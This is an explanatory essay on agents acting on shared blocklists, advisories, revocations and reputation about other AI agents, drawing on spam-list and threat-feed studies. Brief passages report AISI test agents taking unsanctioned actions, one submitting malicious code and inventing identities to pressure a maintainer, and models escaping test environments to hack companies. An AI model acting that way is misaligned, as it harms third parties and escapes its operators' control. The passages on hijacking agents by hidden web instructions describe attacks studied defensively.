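# Should Autonomous Agents Act on Machine-Readable Blocklists and Advisories About Other Agents?

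## What agent blocklists and advisories are

Agent blocklists and advisories are machine-readable lists and warnings that name AI agents, tools or accounts as dangerous. An agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts on someone's behalf without approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and chooses its settings. Agents now deal with strangers' agents, and an agent can download a warning about another and refuse to deal with that agent before any human has read the warning. Whether operators should allow this depends on how often such warnings are wrong and how the errors affect everyone involved.

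Suppose a small publisher's agent needs a manual translated. It finds a translation agent run by someone it has never dealt with and agrees a price. Before sending the file and the payment, it looks up the translator in a feed, a regularly updated stream of entries that software reads automatically. The feed lists the translator with only the explanation "Spam activity". With no other information, the publisher's agent can't tell whether the entry is a true warning about a thief, a competitor's invention, or a mix-up between two agents with similar names. It breaks off the deal, and the translator's operator may never find out why.

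vulture-labs' *Pilot Blocklist* is an add-on for agents on Pilot Protocol, a network through which agents find and connect to one another. It keeps a file that lists each blocked agent's hostname and node number, along with the reason for the block and the time it was made. In the worked example, the reason is "Spam activity". A short script rejects any agent waiting to connect whose hostname is in the file. Operators can share the file, so one operator's block can take effect across a network.

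### Listings, advisories, scores and revocations

A file like this is a blocklist, a machine-readable list of parties that its users are advised to refuse. Each entry is a listing. The body that issues a feed is its publisher, and the agents and operators that use it are its subscribers. The match key is the identifier that the software compares, which in Pilot's case is the hostname. A false positive is a listing or match that flags a harmless party. An allowlist instead names the only parties a subscriber will accept.

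A listing is an accusation by a third party. The publisher needs no connection with the accused and no one's permission. In Pilot's case, anyone who can edit a text file can publish one. A listing amounts only to "refuse this party", and publishers usually don't share whatever evidence they have.

An advisory is a published warning that explains what is wrong with a named party or component and what to do about it. A typical one might warn that a certain version of a tool leaks passwords and recommend installing the next version. Advisories usually come from software makers, security companies or public agencies. ClawSec is an advisory feed built for agents. Unlike a listing, which nearly always leads to a refusal, an advisory often leads to a repair.

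A reputation score, by contrast, is a number summarising what others have reported about a party, so it has no single accuser. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a reputation system in its glossary as infrastructure that collects information about an agent's past conduct and shows it to the agent's counterparties. It adds that such a system depends on persistent identity. Otherwise, an agent could escape its bad reviews by returning under a new name. The reviewers can be anyone the system admits, as in the Ethereum reputation registry proposed in *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025).

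A single number also doesn't show what an agent did to earn it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents should hand tasks to other agents, gives the example of an agent that inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Its score is accurate for those jobs but of little use to a client with a hard one. The paper instead proposes a portfolio of signed credentials, each issued by another agent and tied to a particular skill or setting. It also suggests grading trust, so that a low-trust agent would work under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, whereas a blocklist would shut it out.

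Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. Only the issuer, or someone the issuer has authorised, can do it. Clawdentity is an identity system for agents. Its documentation page *Revocation Model* describes how an agent's owner or an administrator revokes the agent at a registry, which then adds the agent to a list and signs the list again. Proxies, the programs that screen agents' traffic, fetch a fresh copy of the list every 300 seconds by default and then start rejecting the agent's requests. Each entry contains its own identifier, the agent's identifier, the time, and an optional reason of at most 280 characters.

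A revocation means only that the issuer has stopped vouching for a credential. The agent may have turned out to be a fraud, or the owner may have lost a key or retired the agent. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, proposes recording the old status, the new status, the reason, the time and the order of events for every change of status. It also treats lifting a suspension as a different act from issuing a new credential. Such a record would let a subscriber distinguish a temporary suspension from an expulsion.

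In practice, a score easily becomes an accusation. ClawHub, a registry from which agents download add-ons, published a security review of the Pilot add-on on its *Pilot Blocklist* page. In the version reviewed, an example script withdraws trust from every connected agent with a "polo score" below 5 and adds it to the blocklist with the reason "Low polo score". The score summarised other people's reports, but anyone who receives the file gets the accusation without those reports. ClawHub rated this a medium risk because the script could lock out legitimate agents and had no confirmation step or trial mode. It also warned that deleting an entry from the file may not restore the trust the script had withdrawn.

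### Three older systems

Most of the hard evidence about machine-readable accusations comes from three older systems with track records, because nobody has run lists of bad agents for long enough to produce one.

Spam blocklists let mail servers reject junk email before delivering it. Specialist organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of the network addresses and domains that they believe send spam or help others send it. Companies, universities and internet providers that run mail servers subscribe to these lists. A receiving server checks a sender by querying the domain name system, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses, and the reply indicates whether the sender is listed.

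Certificate revocation protects people who visit websites. A site proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a digital document signed by a company or non-profit called a certificate authority. If the site's owner loses control of the secret key that goes with the certificate, or the authority finds that it issued the certificate by mistake, the authority revokes it. The authorities are the publishers, and the subscribers are browsers and other programs that make secure connections, though browser makers often gather the revocations and pass them on to users' machines.

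Security teams at companies and governments exchange threat indicators automatically. An indicator is one checkable sign of a threat, such as an address, a domain, a key or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). An attacked organisation publishes the indicators it found, and others load them into firewalls and monitoring tools to try to stop the same attack. Government agencies, security vendors and industry groups run the exchanges, and an organisation often both publishes and subscribes.

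### Why the question has become practical

In June 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* called for work on reputation signatures and risk scores for agents, and for sharing AI-specific threat intelligence. Malicious agents were mostly an anticipated threat at the time, but a year later there were incidents to share information about.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting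 it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Other cases did end in break-ins. Cybersecurity Dive reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Organisations would want a warning before such an agent reaches them, but there is no standard channel for sending one.

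### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed attempt to build a channel is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations that the chip maker NVIDIA launched in late July, published a draft of it on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the first version and modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which people in aviation report mishaps voluntarily and in confidence.

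Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal under which members would report whenever an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. An operator would still have to report if its agent believed it was in a simulation, which matters because several of the known incidents began as tests. Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials as evidence.

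Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. They would send the exchange a confidential first report within four business days. A public preliminary factual report would follow within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Four business days is quick for an investigation but very slow for an agent that has to decide in the next second whether to accept a connection. The exchange does not try to serve such agents directly.

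The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE's purpose as shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Members would report incidents and receive advice about controls, so SAFE is not a list of banned agents. Software could read some of that advice, since the proposal envisages reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules and reference configurations. A detection rule describes a pattern of activity, regardless of which agent produces it. The draft also mentions allowlists, but these restrict a member's own agent to approved targets. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) includes them among the possible recommendations for unintended access to real systems, along with blocking outbound connections by default and automatically stopping an agent when its permitted scope is uncertain.

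Still, a subscriber that lets its software act on every match to a shared detection rule gives up much the same decision as one that loads a blocklist. A badly written rule would block harmless agents, as a wrong listing does, and perhaps more of them at once.

Companies may not share much through the exchange. Axios noted that the draft contains no safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose damaging facts about themselves. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share, but this is a sponsor's view. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance when the draft came out.

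SAFE has not started work. On 2 September 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced that it had taken over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance. That month the alliance's website front page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. No later announcement up to early December appears to have changed that.

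### Failures that leave nothing to list

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that agent failures often involve behaviour that varies from run to run, with "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". Krell was arguing in favour of SAFE, on the ground that patches and vulnerability numbers are not suited to such failures. This variability is a small difficulty for SAFE but a large one for blocklists, which have no obvious way to handle such failures either. A malicious file can be recognised by a fingerprint that is the same on every computer, but an agent can do a job properly one day and try to deceive somebody over the same job the next.

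The AISI figures support Krell's point. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs of the challenge. Listing the model would also flag every honest business that builds on it. The agent invented the identities behind the fake accounts, so it could evade a listing of those accounts by inventing new ones.

A sceptic of Krell's point might warn, with some reason, against pushing the objection too far, because many bad agents are bad on purpose.

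An operator who sets up an agent to steal deposits wants it to steal every time, and must keep one name or payment address long enough for victims to find it. Listing that name can work much like listing a spammer's server. Listings work less well for honest agents that fail occasionally or that an attacker has hijacked, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. A hijacked agent may soon be harmless again, and its operator is one of the victims.

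Sometimes no single party is at fault. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They point out that every component can perform as expected while the interactions between components cause harm. Agents pick their tools and helper agents as they go, so the combination that caused an incident may never have existed during testing. The cause might be the person who set the task, the data, a malicious tool, a malicious helper, garbled communication between agents or a mistake in deployment, and whoever writes a listing has to choose one of these to blame.

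To make that choice possible, the experts would have a report follow the agent's whole path to the incident:

- The agent's history: all messages between agent and user, the text of its reasoning, the origin of any outside data, and everything it read from or wrote to memory. Changes to memory can reveal tampering that happened long before the harm.
- Its freedom of action, both as designed and as exercised at the time. An agent whose code a human approved is a different case from one that ran the code unsupervised.
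- Its tools and permissions: which tools it could use, which it did use and with what inputs and responses, what it did to the underlying operating system, and under whose identity it acted.
- The chain of delegation, from the human or agent that began the task onwards, with the boundaries of trust along the way.
- The other agents involved, the messages between them and the protocols that coordinated them.

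This is expert judgement, and the experts call the scheme preliminary. The scheme also requires far more than the law does. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to notice a compromise that an attacker planted gradually, and that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The Act requires serious incidents to be reported only once there is harm, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that someone catches before it does any.

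More detailed reports also carry risks. A compromised agent may alter its logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that the report will not show. An attacker might even target a company to make it reveal secrets in the mandatory report. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues favour broad categories over free narrative in standardised reports. They also distinguish the evidence an operator should keep from the part it should disclose, but leave open where to draw the line. A complete record includes the user's messages and the agent's authentication tokens, which no operator can put in a public feed, so subscribers will often have to judge a listing without the evidence needed to confirm or reject it.

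## How an entry identifies the agent it accuses

Subscribers must work out whether a listing applies to the agent they are dealing with, even when they can't see the evidence behind it. Their software does this by comparing match keys, so the choice of key determines whom a listing matches. Subscribers will refuse harmless parties who share a key with the culprit. If the culprit can easily change its key, the listing will soon match nobody, or match whoever uses the old key next.

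### Six possible match keys

| Match key | Who else may share it | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Everyone using the same connection or server, and whoever gets the address next | Often a restart or a newly rented server |
| Domain | Every agent hosted under it, for instance by a marketplace | A small yearly fee for a new one |
| Signing key or certificate | Normally nobody, unless someone copies or steals the key | Nothing for a key; an issuer's agreement for a certificate |
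| Registry number | Nobody at any one moment, but a buyer can inherit it | A new registration |
| Component name and version | Everyone who has installed it | A new release or a new name |
| Operator | All of the operator's agents | Little for an online account, a lot for a verified company |

A signing key is the most precise of these. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, compute each agent's identifier from its public key, so an agent can't choose one that belongs to someone else. But it can easily get a new identifier by generating another key. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls identities "essentially free" in open networks where an identity is just a public key. A certificate is harder to replace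 because an issuer has to vouch for the new key.

A registry number may not keep identifying the same agent. The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 numbers agents in order of registration. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 170,000 of them. Each number is a token that its owner can transfer, and it points to a file describing the agent, which the owner can replace. An innocent buyer of a listed number would inherit the accusation, and a thief could buy a number with a clean record.

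Numbers are also easy to get in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of that chain's total, and the largest transaction created 182. Most numbers are idle. Depending on the chain, only 3% to 15% led to a valid file with at least one address where the agent offers a service. An operator with a stock of idle numbers can switch to another when a publisher lists one. The same agent can also register on several chains, and the only link between those registrations is an unverified declaration in the agent's own file. A listing on one chain therefore applies to the agent's registration on another only if its owner has declared the connection.

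### Shared and recycled addresses

The best measurements of the harm done by a shared key concern network addresses. Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices use one public address at the same time, so listing that address blocks innocent users along with the culprit. With dynamic addressing, an internet provider gives the same address to different customers in turn, so a listing may block a later, innocent customer instead of the culprit.

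*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who had to solve a puzzle to prove they were human whenever they opened a website hosted by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. The cause was spam sent by someone else sharing the user's IP address. Cloudflare advised people in this position to get a new address, which many cannot do or cannot afford.

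To find out how common this was, Ramanathan and colleagues followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They detected NAT addresses through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Their program messaged every BitTorrent connection it knew of at an address and counted the address as shared if at least two users answered at once. For dynamic addresses, they used 16 months of logs from 15,703 small devices that Europe's internet address registry uses for network measurements. They picked the 629 devices whose addresses changed about once a day and treated the whole block of 256 addresses around each of those addresses as dynamic.

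About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one NAT address, and about 53% contained at least one dynamic address. There were 45,100 listings of NAT addresses and 30,600 of dynamic ones. However, of the 2.2 million different addresses listed over the whole period, only about 1.3% (29,700) were identified as NAT addresses and about 1% (22,700) as dynamic. The real shares are probably higher, because the BitTorrent method misses any shared address without two BitTorrent users online, and the measuring devices are mostly in Europe and North America.

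The study's most quoted result is that listing a reused address can affect as many as 78 legitimate users for as many as 44 days. These two maximums may come from different addresses. The program found only two users behind 68.5% of the listed NAT addresses and fewer than ten behind 97.8%. It counted only BitTorrent users, so the busiest address had at least 78 users. The second observation period lasted 44 days, so some listings may have lasted longer.

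Most listings were much shorter. Listed addresses stayed on a list for nine days on average, dynamic addresses for three and NAT addresses for ten. But when an address is reassigned to a new customer daily, even a three-day listing blocks the wrong customers for about two days.

The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, reached through professional mailing lists in the summer of 2019. About 85% used blocklists from outside their organisation, on average two paid lists and ten public ones. 59% used lists to block traffic directly, and about 35% fed them into a system that weighs several kinds of evidence. Only 34 of the 65 answered the questions about reused addresses. Of those, 26 said dynamic addressing made lists less accurate, and 19 said the same of NAT used across a whole internet provider. Operators who had had trouble with reused addresses may have been more likely to answer,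 so these shares may not hold for operators in general. Some had already built workarounds. A few overrode listings by hand for addresses they believed to be dynamic, and one checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers.

*Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), Ramanathan's summary for the Asia-Pacific address registry, APNIC, proposes that publishers put reused addresses on a separate "greylist" so that subscribers can send that traffic for closer inspection. In the original study, the choice depends on the threat. A network under a flood of traffic meant to knock it offline should block every listed address and accept that some legitimate traffic will be lost, whereas a spam filter can delay a doubtful message. Agents that run on the same cloud service can also share addresses, so a publisher that lists them by address would face the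 same problem.

### A "helper" mistaken for "helper-plus"

Even a precise key fails if the software compares it carelessly. ClawSec, the advisory feed for agents, publishes warnings about "skills", add-ons for the agent software OpenClaw. The documentation for version 0.0.6, on ClawHub's *clawsec-feed* page, includes a sample entry for a malicious skill, "helper-plus", that sends user data to an outside server. The entry lists two affected versions, "helper-plus@1.0.0" and "helper-plus@1.0.1", and its recommended action is "Remove immediately".

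The page also has a script for checking installed skills against the feed. The script works as follows:

1. It collects all the affected names in the feed into one block of text.
2. It takes the folder name of each installed skill, which normally contains no version number.
3. It searches for that folder name anywhere in the text.
4. If it finds the name, it prints a warning and the advisory.

If a user has a harmless skill called "helper", the script warns that it has a security advisory and prints the advice to remove it, because the name "helper" appears inside "helper-plus@1.0.0". A skill called "plus" would get the same warning. The script also never compares versions, so it would flag a repaired "helper-plus" 1.0.2 too.

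The script can also miss a real match. It skips any folder whose name contains a character other than a letter, digit, hyphen or underscore, so it leaves a malicious skill with a dot in its name out of the comparison. It does print a notice when it skips a folder. The restriction is a security measure meant to stop the script from running commands hidden in a folder's name.

The error remains in a later version. Tessl's *clawsec-feed* page, whose installation instructions refer to version 0.0.11, has the same matching steps, as does Implexa's *ClawSec Feed* page. The related ClawSec suite handles versions better. According to Tessl's *clawsec-suite* page, its installer accepts a version number along with the name. If the user omits the number, any advisory that names the skill counts as a match, and the installer stops until the user confirms a second time.

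The sample script does little damage because it only prints a warning and the documentation tells the agent to notify its user. An agent that followed the printed advice on its own would delete a harmless tool. A simple fix is to split each entry at the "@", require the whole name to match, and then compare versions.

### Returning under a new name

Matching every entry to the correct identity doesn't help if the accused agent can drop that identity and take another. Friedman and Resnick (2001) model this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see each identity's past actions. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave for good, and the same number of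 newcomers replace them.

If nobody can change identity, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated without cause in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. Apart from occasional mistakes, everyone earns close to 1 per round.

This arrangement fails when new identities are free, because a player can cheat, collect 2, discard the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could agree to end all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would shut down the whole market.

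Friedman and Resnick solve this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to cooperate with established players even though they will often cheat it. Cheats then gain nothing by starting again under a new identity, because they would have to go through the same treatment again. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth leave and about 11% if a fifth leave, and honest newcomers bear most of it.

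Friedman and Resnick also prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. To deter cheats from switching identities, any arrangement must make an old identity worth sufficiently more than a new one. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to move value from newcomers to established players.

Like the arrangement that fails, a blocklist punishes known offenders and treats everyone else, including strangers, as harmless. Where identities are free, listings are effective only if subscribers also treat unknown agents worse, for instance by asking them to deliver before payment or giving them only small jobs. This makes a blocklist somewhat more like an allowlist. The resulting loss could be large for agents because operators can create and retire them quickly, and in the model the loss grows with turnover.

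Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid the dues. The first is an entry fee, which makes each new identity expensive, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out poor honest people. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community, using cryptography that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without making anyone reveal their name to the community. For agents, the intermediary would have to check the operator, because anyone can copy an agent and one person can run many.

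One weakness in the argument is that an agent with a free new identity still has to rebuild its customer base. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agent markets in which a good reputation brings an agent more business. At any time the agent can stay honest, or take part of the money entrusted to it and restart with a damaged or empty record. It stays honest if the future income it would lose, plus the cost of restarting, exceeds what it can take. That cost includes the time needed to win customers back, so it can be large even when registration is cheap.

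A good reputation also makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to an agent that has one. Gatta and colleagues examine deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats. These make cheating less attractive, but they also make honest work more expensive. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a listing will deter established agents most and throwaway agents least, and a thief who needs only one victim can use a throwaway agent.

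### Listing one agent or its whole operator

Publishers can respond to discarded names by listing the operator and refusing all of its current and future agents. One precedent is SPEWS, an anonymously run spam list of the early 2000s, which began by listing a spammer's own addresses. If the internet provider kept the spammer as a customer, SPEWS widened the listing to neighbouring addresses. This put pressure on the provider to act, but it also penalised many of the provider's customers who had done nothing wrong.

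An entry that lists a whole organisation can stop more attacks, but it also shuts out every honest agent the organisation runs. In a simulation by Nguyen and Husain, revoking a compromised partner organisation raised the share of its attacks that failed from 37% to 93%.

The number of agents affected depends on who counts as the operator. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets, the accounts that hold tokens on a blockchain, owned nearly 19,000 of the agents registered on Ethereum (58.5%). On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% owned only 12.1%. Part of the concentration comes from platforms that register agents and distribute the identities to others. A publisher that treated such a platform's wallet as a single operator could list thousands of unrelated customers for one customer's fraud, much as SPEWS listed other customers of providers that hosted spammers.

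It would be sensible to list the single agent first and widen the listing only if the same operator keeps coming back or refuses to remove an agent it knows to be harmful. The entry should also show whether the accusation is against the agent itself or only its operator. Subscribers could then refuse the accused agent and just be more careful with those listed because of their operator, as they would with reused addresses under Ramanathan's greylist.

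### When the agent changes

An agent can keep its name and key while almost everything else about it changes. Its operator may replace the language model, rewrite the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or change its tools. It is then unclear whether a listing from before the change is still about the same agent.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can survive the replacement of its model, server and harness (the program that runs the model and connects it to tools). On this view, the agent's continuity lies in its identity, memory, code and authorised succession from one version to the next. Identifying agents this way fits how users think of a personal assistant, and it prevents an operator from clearing an agent's record by switching models. But the paper also accepts that the model and harness shape what the agent does, which is what a subscriber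 wants to predict.

Behaviour can also change without anyone intending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a long-running agent that lost its assigned persona on the second turn of a conversation because the system prompt no longer stated it. The model described itself instead as "Claude, an AI assistant", and even 15 turns of earlier conversation didn't preserve the persona. The study covers one model family and one software set-up, so nobody knows how common such lapses are. But a counterparty that looked only at the agent's account would have seen no sign of the change.

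Whether a listing should survive a change to the agent depends on what caused the harm. If the operator built the agent to steal, the listing should stand even if the operator replaces the model. If a poisoned tool caused the harm, removing the tool may fix the agent, and the listing should then lapse or move to the tool.

### What the new identity proposals bind together

Several proposals from 2026 try to connect an agent's name to what is running under that name. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation issues certificates that tie an agent's key to the organisation and a role. The organisation also records the agent's approved model, its tool list and a hash of its system prompt, a fingerprint that changes with almost any edit to the text. Each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiving organisation compares with the record.

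Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack between two of them. Three of the attacks changed what an agent was running but left its key and certificate unchanged, so identity checks alone couldn't catch them. The table gives the share of attempts that failed with no defences and with the added checks.

| Attack | No defences | With checks on what the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
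| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Rewriting the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulation ran as a single program that compared the values directly, so there was no separate machine that might misreport what it was running. It also checked an agent only when a request first entered the network, and didn't check the other agents that the request went on to reach. The design itself is limited because the agent's own organisation writes the record. The check catches agents that depart from what their organisation approved, but a dishonest organisation can approve an agent that steals, and that agent will pass every time.

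Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, tie four layers together in a scheme they call ABCD:

- **Algorithm:** hashes of the model and its configuration, with a version label.
- **Behaviour:** measurements over a period, such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests.
- **Cryptographic identity:** a unique identifier and the keys that prove control of it.
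- **Delegation:** the human owner, what the owner has authorised the agent to do, and for how long.

Ramil and colleagues stress that a model's hash can't identify an agent by itself, because every agent built from the same release shares it. They use the behaviour layer to detect a secretly replaced model. In their example, an agent's documents give a maximum response time of 200 milliseconds, but over 30 days it takes 220. A swapped model might explain the mismatch, but they acknowledge that an overloaded server could too. A publisher that listed agents on this evidence would wrongly accuse some whose servers were just overloaded.

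Either scheme would allow a more exact listing that names a key, a configuration and an owner. If the configuration later changed, subscribers would know that the accusation might be out of date and could ask for a new review. But a configuration hash works much better on an allowlist than on a blocklist, because adding one space to a system prompt changes the hash. Subscribers using an allowlist would refuse the altered agent until someone approved it, while those using a blocklist would let it in. To keep out someone who wants to evade it, a listing has to name something harder to replace, such as a verified owner or a certificate that the issuer won't readily reissue.

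## What shared lists catch, miss and get wrong

A listing's claim about an agent can be false even when the listing names the right agent. A list whose entries are all true still does little good if it omits most of the agents that later attack its subscribers. Researchers have measured both problems, and how late entries arrive, for lists of network addresses, domains and files.

The case for sharing is that attackers repeat themselves. An agent that takes a deposit and vanishes will try the same trick on its next customer, who knows nothing about the last one. If the first victim publishes a report and everyone else checks it, one customer loses a deposit instead of fifty. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, point out that each organisation an attacker hits sees only its own case. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, compare Locky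 and WannaCry, two programs that locked victims' files for ransom. The attacks came almost a year apart, but both programs received commands over Tor, an anonymising network, and Jin and colleagues argue that knowledge of Locky could have helped defenders prepare for WannaCry. Reports are also easy to copy, so one that protects ten subscribers can protect a thousand with little extra work.

### What one large shared list added

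The most direct measurement of the benefit comes from a list that volunteers built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in March 2020, and over 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months. The coalition published a free blocklist of malicious domains.

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the list until 1 July 2020, by which time 46,832 domains had appeared on it. The study checked whether the companies that run and sell domain names had already switched each domain off, or whether Google Safe Browsing, the service that major browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages, had already flagged it. For 58.4% of the domains, one of these had happened first, so the list added little. For the other 41.6%, these defences acted later or not at all. The list was ahead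 of them more often, for 74.9% of domains, among those with pandemic-related words in their names, which were the threats it was set up to catch.

Some established defenders also benefited from the list. Quad9, a free service that looks up domain names and refuses to connect users to malicious ones, began using it on 6 May 2020. Its coverage of the listed domains had fallen as low as 30% before then, but afterwards it blocked nearly all of them.

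The comparison probably overstates how much the list added. The coalition checked submissions with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file or address with dozens of security companies' tools. It automatically accepted domains flagged by at least ten scanners, sent doubtful cases to human volunteers and dropped domains flagged by fewer than four. Customers of those companies may therefore already have been protected from many of the "extra" domains. No one knows how many attacks the list stopped either, because the study counted domains rather than the people who would have visited them.

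The ten-scanner rule kept errors down but excluded most of what the volunteers contributed. Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's sharing group reached the list. To measure the rule's effect, Bouwman and colleagues gathered about 3 million domains with pandemic-related words in their names. Only 610 had enough detections to pass, and another 5,767 fell into the doubtful range. Requiring four detections instead of ten would have admitted roughly ten times as many domains, though an unknown share of them would have been harmless. Existing scanners are worst at recognising new kinds of attack, so requiring them to agree tends to exclude the reports that would help subscribers most. A publisher that waited for several security companies to confirm each report about an agent would face the same problem.

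### How much the lists miss

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints, some free and some paid, collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. Measuring a feed's coverage, the share of all attackers it includes, requires an independent count of attackers. No such count exists for most threats, but there is a good approximation for scanners, which are computers that probe the internet for machines to break into.

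The University of California, San Diego monitors a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact many of them, so Li and colleagues counted an address as a scanner if it tried 25 of them on the same port within five minutes. They found 20.7 million scanners in three months. The nine feeds meant to list scanners together contained only 1.7% of them. That figure may understate the feeds' usefulness, since an address that scans once and disappears may not matter much to subscribers. But among scanners that probed over 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, the feeds together still listed only about 10%.

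For other kinds of attack, the best clue to coverage is how much the feeds overlap. Most entries appeared in just one feed: 73% for scanners, 88% for password-guessing computers, and over 97% for spam, malware and the other categories. If every feed listed most of the attackers, most entries would appear in more than one feed.

Expensive feeds seem to have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. Vendors don't collect indicators at random. If they did, the share of one vendor's indicators that also appeared in the other's feed would estimate the other's coverage, and each vendor would be seeing only a few per cent of what these groups use. But if one mostly watches banks in Europe and the other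 mostly watches factories in Asia, their overlap will understate how much each sees in the area it watches.

*The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026), an analysis of two decades of public threat reports, identifies strong biases among vendors towards particular regions and industries. Overlap between vendors is typically low. A few core providers can give a subscriber broad awareness, but each further source adds less than the one before.

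Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who pay for such feeds, and poor coverage didn't seem to trouble them much. They valued feeds mainly for saving their analysts' time. When an agent acts on a feed by itself, there is no analyst whose time the feed can save, so missed threats matter more to the agent's operator.

Jin and colleagues asked whether publicly shared data could keep up with the volume of attacks. They collected about 6 million objects published between 2014 and 2023 in STIX, the most widely used machine-readable format for threat information. The providers they studied shared an average of 2,063 unique objects a day, while the testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The numbers aren't directly comparable because one object can describe a whole family of programs, but the gap is so large that public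 sharing almost certainly misses a great deal.

### How often the entries are wrong

Nobody can investigate every address on a list of half a million, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were clearly wrong or that no subscriber could safely block. They checked for addresses that no network was using at the time, addresses of popular websites, and addresses of content delivery networks, which serve hundreds of thousands of sites from shared machines.

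Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was not in use, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1% of the entries. In one paid spam feed the share was nearly 79%, probably on purpose, because some spam lists include whole ranges of addresses that criminals own, used or not. Other entries are harder to justify. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A paid malware feed added 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, about 1.6% of its new entries, and blocking any one of them could cut off many unrelated sites.

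These figures are a minimum, because the method can detect when a feed lists Dropbox but would miss a small translation business listed by mistake. But most of the entries that Li and colleagues could check in another way were right. Of the addresses in the scanner feeds, 85% had scanned the monitored addresses, and some of the remaining 15% may have scanned elsewhere.

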